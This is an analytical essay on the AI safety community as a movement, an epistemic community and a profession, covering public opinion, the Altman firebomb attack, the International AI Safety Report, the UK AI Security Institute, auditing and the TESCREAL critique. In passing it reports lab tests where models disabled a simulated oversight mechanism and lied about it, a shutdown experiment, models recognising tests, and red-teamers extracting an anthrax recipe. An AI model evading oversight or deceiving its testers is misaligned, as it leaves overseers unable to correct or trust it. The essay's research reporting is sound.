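The public loosely agrees with the campaigners. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72 per cent of British respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 42 per cent deliberately limited their use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. But people who favour regulation may not care enough to vote on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome.

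Rogers suspects that some experts are dismissive of the public, but she takes more seriously those who fear that mass politics would divide opinion on AI along party lines. PauseAI's American branch shares that fear. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, used to work in environmental policy and saw climate change become a partisan issue in the United States.

### Which worries make people act

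Sherman and McCoy could be right about the need for a crowd and still lack a way to assemble one around extinction. Social Change Lab tested this with a trial in March 2026. It divided 3,467 British adults at random into groups, had them read about different harms from AI, and measured their willingness to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the scores for several themes on an index whose highest value was 100:

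| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Loss of jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index compares the themes with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, and the gap between two scores does not measure how many extra people a message would bring. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of the stated willingness to act was real. Surveys often find job loss near the top of people's fears about AI, but in this trial it ranked well behind the environment as a reason to act.

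An earlier test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues gave a similar result. They tried messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They suspect that people already in the AI safety community are unusual in being moved by talk of extinction.

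Both organisations want the public to mobilise, but neither had an obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. A more important limit is that each test measured only the response to a short message, while a movement also needs people who keep turning up. Reichstadter and Trazzi went on hunger strike because of the extinction message, which moves few other people. A group recruited over electricity bills might be much larger but lose interest once the bills came down.

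These results strengthen both Sherman's case for side roads and Leicht's fear of where they lead. If extinction is the weakest message, most people in a crowd large enough to frighten politicians will have come for another reason. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants offer some reassurance. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not test whether campaigning on present harms would reduce concern about extinction.

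### The firebomb and the radical flank

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about existential risk. Within the following two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first man.

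Over about two years, the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, an online forum open to anyone, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. That is not many messages, and they show that he took an interest in the group, not that it recruited or encouraged him. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many strangers on Reddit and Instagram applauded the attack.

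An earlier alarm came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat linked to Stop AI. The group alleged that a senior member had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI then stressed its distance from Stop AI, but it had organised a protest with the same man the year before.

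The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members do to its moderates. Herbert Haines, who developed the idea, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money in the 1960s as more militant ones became prominent, apparently because some donors preferred to deal with the moderates. Rogers gives the British example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, and the group itself said its direct action had not achieved its goals, but Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing attention to insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes.

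In experiments, disruptive protests have hurt the protesters' reputation but not necessarily their cause. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes two studies in which people judged disruptive climate protesters more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes an experiment that used real news instead of invented protests. The researchers randomly picked 100 British articles about disruptive protests, favouring those with more readers, and compared 2,573 people who had just read one with 649 who had not. Readers were more likely to consider the environment an important issue, and most of the other changes in opinion also favoured the cause, though nobody knows how long such changes last.

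Brent Simpson and colleagues found in 2022 that radical tactics could increase support for a moderate group, because the moderates looked more reasonable beside the radicals. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only if the public can tell the two kinds of group apart. He doubts the public could do this in AI safety, where organisations share donors and most people have never heard of any of them.

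The Center for AI Safety seems to share his concern. It hired Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025 and dismissed him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. None of the British studies tested the effect of anything like April's attempt to burn an executive's home, so they give little reason to think it won't hurt the movement. Rogers herself warned that violence can bring down a whole movement.

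### How Europeans kept out genetically modified crops

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops shows how a broad coalition can affect a new technology. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Greenpeace, consumer groups and small farmers objected to GM crops for different reasons, including food safety, wildlife and the power of seed companies, but they could all support one demand, to keep the crops out of European food and fields.

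British supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998. The following year, several governments blocked new approvals throughout the European Union until 2004. Since 2015, individual EU countries have been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. Law-breaking did not cause the campaign to fail. In 1999, the head of Greenpeace in Britain and 27 other people cut down a trial crop of maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

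The sociologist Rachel Schurman attributed much of this success to the structure of the food industry. Supermarkets had little to gain from GM soya and a lot to lose if shoppers stopped trusting them, so campaigners could pressure the seed companies' customers. AI companies are harder to pressure this way because many of their customers like the product. The nearest equivalent to the supermarket may be the local council that has to approve a data centre. A petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project in one small Pennsylvania town, but its supporters were defending their town, and the company could look for another site.

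That difference matters more for AI than it did for maize. European shoppers got most of what they wanted even though farmers in North and South America kept planting GM crops. People who fear extinction would gain little from a pause only in Europe, so the November marchers addressed both Trump and Xi.

The campaign against GM crops also succeeded without winning the scientific argument. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed a decade of research it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones, but most European governments still kept GM crops out of their countries' fields.

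## The International AI Safety Report and the UK AI Security Institute: expertise with a government mandate

Scientific advice did little to change European policy on GM crops, but experts tend to have more influence on subjects unfamiliar to politicians. Since 2023 many governments have wanted advice on the dangers of advanced AI, and Britain has hired researchers from the AI safety community to provide it. Part of the community may therefore have become a body of official experts, which is neither quite an academic field nor a social movement.

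### What Haas meant by an epistemic community

Peter Haas wanted to explain how governments come to agree on problems that none of them fully understands, such as damage to the ozone layer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

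- Values, which give them a reason to act together.
- Causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and so about which policies would reduce it.
- Tests of validity, meaning agreed standards for deciding whether a claim in their subject is sound.
- A policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Members of a social movement share values but may disagree about causes, while members of a profession share methods and causal beliefs but can want very different things. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, and the followers of John Maynard Keynes may form an epistemic community within it. Haas expected members of an epistemic community, but not interest groups, to withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

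Such experts gain influence when politicians are uncertain, often after a crisis. A minister who doesn't understand a problem can't tell which policy would serve her country, or even her own career. The experts explain the problem's causes and the probable effects of each policy, and so help define the country's interests. They also rule out some options before anyone votes. If they get posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. But Haas recognised that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails.

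Nuclear arms control shows how this can work for a danger that nobody can test. There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on theories and models to predict what one would be like. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in developing these ideas and spreading them abroad. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists argued that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through. When American officials put this to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he objected that defensive weapons save lives. Scientists from the two countries kept discussing it at private conferences, and in 1972 their governments signed the treaty limiting missile defences.

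The AI safety community as a whole does not fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community well, though Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to it more loosely. Its members share a concern about catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely it is, whether a forum post can settle a technical question, and whether to ask governments for preparation or a ban. The smaller group with official roles has had to agree on what to tell governments.

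### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, run the report's secretariat.

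The original rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair choose the writers and gave him the final say on scope and wording. Each country that attended the summit nominated someone to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. If the panel could not agree, the chair decided, and members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules barred policy recommendations and allowed the writers to use good sources that had not been peer-reviewed, which matters in a subject where so much work appears as preprints.

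Some of the panel's members are not AI specialists. Ireland's representative, the deputy head of the country's research funding agency, told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a conduit to Irish experts (*‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025).

The second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides the chair. Fourteen gave a university as their employer, and about a dozen gave a charity, think tank or similar organisation, such as Apollo Research. None worked for a company that builds the most advanced models, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on a draft. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is near. The informal reviewers included Marius Hobbhahn of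 Apollo, Anton Leicht, and Roel Dobbe, a critic of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Critics therefore had a real opportunity to object. But the arrangement depends heavily on Bengio's fairness, and he is not neutral about AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to ban superintelligence. The 2026 edition includes a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent his views.

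### The climate model

When the UK government published the rules, it said they were inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The rules differ most from the IPCC's in how much power they give governments over the text.

| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the writers? | The chair | A bureau of scientists elected by governments, mostly from people whom governments and other organisations nominate |
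| Who reviews the drafts? | Outside specialists, national nominees, senior advisers, companies and charities | Experts and governments, in several rounds |
| Who settles the wording? | The chair and the writers | The authors write the full report, but governments approve its summary line by line |
| How do objectors record their views? | The 2024 rules offered panel members a footnote or an appendix | Governments negotiate towards consensus and can ask to have differing views recorded |

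Line-by-line approval is slow and gives governments a chance to remove what embarrasses them. In 2014, delegates cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary on reducing emissions, although the graphs stayed in the full report. But governments find it hard to dismiss a summary they have approved. No government has to approve any sentence of the AI report, so Bengio's team can produce a new edition in about a year, and a government that dislikes the result can withhold its support. The panel for the 2024 interim edition included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report.

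As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council should be able to amend and approve the reports of a planned United Nations panel by a two-thirds majority. The panel now exists and has 40 members. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). It makes no policy recommendations either, because Bengio thinks they would politicise its work, as Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported. Since Bengio leads both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

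### A consensus or a range of opinion

Bengio and his colleagues conclude that current AI systems cannot escape human control in the way that worries people most, because they fail at long tasks and lose track of their progress. They also describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

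The International AI Safety Report's discussion of the future mainly describes disagreement. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. It also reports that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

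The second edition therefore reports a consensus about the present and a range of opinion about the future. This honestly describes a divided field, but "some experts" could mean one in twenty or half of them, so a policymaker cannot learn from the report whether most experts fear losing control of AI. Surveys of AI researchers, for all their faults, give a better idea of the proportions. The IPCC uses a stricter vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and in 2021 governments approved its statement that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet.

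Climate scientists took a long time to reach that point. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. She compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because the people weighing it have biases. She wants to keep these strict standards but fears that AI will develop faster than researchers can meet them.

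One of Cotra's examples is a METR experiment, which found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When the researchers tried to study newer tools, the design failed because some participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra still thinks researchers could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, because each new model gives them more to test.

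The second edition is also narrower in scope than the first. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They expected the UN panel to consider wider concerns. This moved the report closer to the narrow usage of "AI safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticised.

### A laboratory inside the government

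The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models itself. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it originated in a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November as the AI Safety Institute.

The institute's staff try to make models do things their developers have forbidden. The reporter watched four of them send a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The staff have found serious gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report them to the companies. In April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

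Many of the institute's leaders came from the companies and universities where the AI safety community already worked. Its website, where the AI Security Institute describes its staff and budget, lists these former employers:

- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. She also advises the prime minister on AI.
- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Christopher Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.
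- Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. Most of the staff can earn up to £145,000, and many have turned down far more from AI companies.

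These appointments gave the community access to government, as Haas would expect, but the appointees do not simply repeat its existing beliefs. The neuroscientist Summerfield, for example, compared research on AI scheming to the flawed studies of signing apes.

The institute receives £66 million a year, which makes the British state one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. Some of the institute's money supports outside researchers, including in universities. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had raised more than £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the Alignment Project's advisers include several professors, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris,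 who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research.

This funding gives academics an alternative to relying on philanthropists. But Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that about £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. The institute is therefore distributing money from a company whose models it tests. The grants go to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers, but the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it may need to criticise.

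The institute also depends on companies for access, because it has no power to regulate them. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Outsiders cannot easily tell which is more accurate, since the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

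### From safety to security

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change.

Both statements were partly true. The institute still lists alignment among its research areas, as well as how to control AI systems whose aims may differ from their developers'. It also studies whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, so it still works on the safety community's oldest concerns under its new name. Research on bias, which matters more to AI ethics than to AI safety, lost official support. However, a list of research areas doesn't show how staff divide their time or what they would have studied under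 the old name.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) called AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. White House officials, for example, included protection from discrimination in their idea of a safe system, while a California bill focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage. This vagueness helped the community find allies, but it also let the government funding the work choose the meaning it preferred, and British ministers chose the one closest to national security.

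The politics had also changed. A few days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2020 Belfield had warned that experts might lose influence as AI became more politicised. In Britain the researchers still seem to have a lot of influence over methods and experiments, but ministers decide the work's purpose. A research topic is less likely to be dropped if its supporters can describe it as a matter of security.

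### Whether a profession is forming

Governments can also create work for experts by requiring companies to hire them. A 2026 Illinois law requires large AI developers to have independent audits, and California's register of AI auditors helps people find out who does this work. A 1976 American law that required tests for mutagens created a market for genetic toxicologists, and audit laws could do the same for people who test AI models.

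However, they may not get the work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for control over tasks. A group tries to persuade the public, lawmakers and employers that a problem belongs to it. Abstract knowledge is most useful for this because it lets the group redefine the problem in its own terms. Americans once took their personal troubles mainly to the clergy. In the early twentieth century, psychiatrists redefined many of these troubles as psychological problems and took over much of the work, before losing a good deal of it to psychologists and social workers.

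Several groups could audit AI, depending on what auditors have to check. If they mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety policy, accountants have long experience of similar work. Deloitte, one of the largest accountancy firms, was among the companies that reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing for qualified auditors. If auditors have to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have a stronger claim to the work.

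Haas, summarising earlier sociologists, lists five marks of a profession: a reputation for authority, society's approval, barriers to entry, a code of conduct and a commitment to service. AI safety researchers have some authority with governments, and most of them believe they are serving the public. Audit laws are a form of official approval. But nobody needs a licence to call herself an AI safety researcher, and no professional body can bar her for doing the work badly. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that people belong to the community because of shared concerns, without any formal procedure for joining.

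AI auditors also lack methods reliable enough to support a professional guarantee. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load, and another engineer can check her figures. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI model will perform afterwards, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An auditor can report that she found no dangerous behaviour, but she doesn't know enough to certify that the model is safe.

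AI auditors would also need rules to keep them independent. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect auditors and discipline them. AI auditors would face a similar temptation to please their clients, since only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an auditor who offends one of them loses a large part of the market.

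## What each description implies for trust, funding and membership

Critics who call the AI safety community a movement, an ideology or a religion mean that outsiders should trust its claims less. They treat its beliefs as a reason to check its work, just as readers have a reason to check the work of an AI auditor who depends on her clients, even though she may report exactly what she finds. Chen (2023) wrote in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the camp worried about extinction includes "true believers" in effective altruism, who exaggerate the danger to the point where only they can secure humanity's future.

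### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case of this kind in 2024, in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They wanted to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation. They argue that the rest is seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Supporters of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism look forward to minds far beyond today's human ones, and often to settling space. Many of AI safety's first members came from the communities around the next two, rationalism and effective altruism. Longtermism, the last, is the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

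Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle back to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their article, reports that they also find the old eugenicists' attitudes, including the preoccupation with IQ, still common in these communities. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that people building AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups.

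This claim about what drives the race allows for many exceptions. Torres has contacts at Google DeepMind who are critical of the whole worldview. Globaia notes, in a digest of the article for general readers, that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

Torres also points out that some longtermists count our descendants as part of humanity even if they are machines or redesigned people. By that definition, our species could disappear without "human extinction" having occurred. Most people who sign a statement about extinction probably take it to mean the end of our species.

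### Whether a belief's origin counts against it

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Several founders of genetic toxicology, for example, hoped to rescue a form of eugenics, but the chemicals they warned about did cause mutations.

The history is also open to dispute. Gebru and Torres can show that eugenics is one source of the bundle, but there are others. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine's purpose had better be the one we really want. Neither belonged to a transhumanist movement. Effective altruism owes a great deal to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief.

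Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label picks out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but objects that it covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Plenty of effective altruists also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People will worry about AI if they think it might kill everyone within 30 years, and more about climate change if they don't, whatever they believe about future generations.

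Brennan is less convincing on Torres's motives. Brennan ends the essay by attributing the whole critique to a rejection of technological progress, based on passages where Torres called for an end to innovation and growth. But Torres has also said that harsh criticism of AI can help people get the most benefit from it.

A belief's origin matters when a reader has little else to judge it by. If someone would have predicted catastrophe whatever the evidence, we learn nothing from her prediction. The TESCREAL argument therefore gives some reason to doubt forecasts of extinction that outsiders can only take on trust, but very little reason to doubt an experiment on reward hacking, which anyone with the skills can repeat.

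Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that a machine meant to do everything has no defined use, so engineers cannot design adequate tests of which uses are safe. Bengio and colleagues, whom few would call opponents of AI safety, share some of this doubt about tests before release.

Criticism of this second kind is scarcer than it should be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the case against existential risk from AI, although such criticism was common in the media. Some has appeared since, including *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. It points out that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively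 more attractive causes. This kind of work is more useful for judging whether the danger is real than tracing the community's origins.

### The comparison with religion

Gebru and Torres compare the bundle to a religion because it holds that AGI could bring either paradise or apocalypse. Brennan replies that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

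The AI safety community's resemblance to a religion is little evidence about AI itself. In the 1940s and 1950s, physicists warned that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation while others promised almost unlimited nuclear power, and those weapons were real. It would be more useful to compare how the AI safety community and churches treat members who doubt a central belief. Some churches expel them, and some let them stay and argue.

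### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Research can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, a researcher who cares little about some groups of people might prove a correct theorem but still be a poor choice to decide whose safety matters.

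Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro are mainly concerned with that second problem in *Whose Safety?* (2026). They start from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were humanity. They suspected that AI safety does the same when it decides which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias. To test this, they had language models classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities.

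That zero is less striking than it looks because of how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They acknowledge the difficulty and offer other measures, but one of these, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety. Ethics papers also rarely named Black communities, with 77 out of 4,226 doing so. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them. Silva and Oduro did not code race in general machine-learning papers, so their data can't show whether safety researchers neglect race more than other machine-learning researchers do.

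Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. The safety figure also needs careful reading, because a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as a mention of harm.

Silva and Oduro's best evidence concerns the tools used for safety. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models behave, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these failures as problems of ethics, but when a safety technique fails for some of its users, that is a safety failure on almost any definition. Silva and Oduro have found a real blind spot, though they have not shown that it comes from eugenics. Researchers who learn a subject from the same few papers will tend to share its omissions, regardless of what their intellectual predecessors believed.

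### When values may guide research

Silva and Oduro are open about their values, as Michael Soulé was when he founded conservation biology. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued that whether values are a problem depends on how scientists use them. In her view, scientists may rely on values directly when choosing what to study and judging which experiments are ethical. When they interpret results, they may use values only to decide how much evidence to demand, because some mistakes do more harm than others, and never as a substitute for evidence.

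Douglas had earlier used the example of liver slides from rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists had to decide whether doubtful growths were cancers. In 1980 a pathologist working for the Environmental Protection Agency found more cancers than Dow Chemical's researchers had. Ten years later, a panel working for the paper industry found fewer. Counting the doubtful growths produces false alarms, and leaving them out risks missing a poison, so anyone reading the slides had to accept one risk or the other.

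An AI researcher faces the same choice when a transcript leaves it unclear whether a model is deceiving its tester. She can justify counting doubtful cases on the grounds that missing a real one would be so harmful, provided she says so and reports how many there were. Her organisation's need for publicity would not justify counting them.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses related reasoning against people who dismiss AI risk, arguing that a larger possible harm deserves attention at a lower probability. This is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more probable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, traces part of the dispute to different standards for how much evidence justifies precaution. Two of its sceptical speakers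 thought nobody could validly put a probability on AI doom.

Douglas's rule is hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot see which role a value played in someone's judgement. Helen Longino looked to the community instead. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she described how anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution interpreted chipped stones as hunting tools, while those who thought women's gathering mattered more interpreted them as tools for preparing plants. The stones fitted both interpretations, and people who shared an assumption were unlikely to notice it.

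Longino asked four things of a scientific community: places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response to it, public standards, and intellectual authority that does not depend on social position. The AI safety community does well at providing places to publish criticism but worse at separating intellectual authority from social position, as the rules for joining the Alignment Forum show. By Longino's criteria, safety researchers who reject Wynter's theory should still want critics such as Silva and Oduro at their conferences.

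### An invented example of motive and evidence

Simple arithmetic can show how much a researcher's motive should matter. In an invented example, a danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real. A test gives an alarming result 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't.

If 100 of 200 such dangers are real, testing each once produces 80 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so a danger that raises an alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being real. If a motivated team repeats the test whenever the first result is reassuring, and reports any alarm, the second run adds 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones, for totals of 96 and 36. The chance that a reported danger is real then falls to 96/132, or about 73 per cent.

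An outside team then runs the test once on each reported danger and publishes whatever it finds:

| What the reader knows | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One team ran the test once and found an alarming result | 80% |
| A motivated team ran it up to twice and reported an alarm | 73% |
| An outside team then found the same | 91% |
| The outside team did not find it | 40% |

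In this example, the team's motive lowered the chance by seven percentage points, and one outside replication raised it by more than that. With a team willing to try ten times, the chance would be lower, at about 53 per cent after its alarm and only about 82 per cent after a successful replication.

Hidden runs mislead readers, whatever the researcher's motive. A campaigner who announces her plan in advance and reports every run gives readers as much evidence as an indifferent scientist would. A company hoping to show that its model is safe can mislead them in the other direction by repeating a test until the result is reassuring. A reader can therefore use motive to decide what to check for, such as unreported runs or doubtful cases counted in the researcher's favor, but not to judge whether the claim is false.

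Replication is this valuable only if the two teams' errors are independent. Outsiders who repeated Palisade's shutdown experiment with the same ambiguous instructions would have repeated its weakness. Replication also seems rare, judging by Navaie's small pilot.

### What a donor should pay for

A donor who thinks of AI safety as a field should pay for such checks, even though they seldom make anyone famous. The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a useful model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund it, so neither side can easily call it biased. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that people died sooner in American cities with more fine particles in the air. When the agency used the study to justify new limits, industry groups demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, whose outside analysts confirmed the main result in 2000.

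The same donor would pay for doctoral and permanent posts, because a researcher whose job is secure for four years can risk disappointing her funder. One reader of Transformer advised researchers to combine several sources of income for the same reason. The reader also complained that some funders judge a programme by how many people it moves into full-time safety work, which is closer to how a movement measures success.

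Less popular topics also need funding. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming, controlling untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these subjects are prominent in the community's public arguments. Many studies of them appear in preprints and company reports, so the true imbalance is probably smaller. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the technical agenda was inadequate by itself and that safety also required studying how people and institutions use AI. About 1 per cent of the safety papers in the collection studied people.

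A donor who sees the AI safety community as a social movement would prioritise funding for organisers, training for spokespeople and alliances with groups that have their own members, such as unions and churches. She would want this whether or not she favoured a mass movement, since even a small lobby needs allies. Her spending should follow the political calendar, because even an excellent campaign can't affect a vote that has already taken place.

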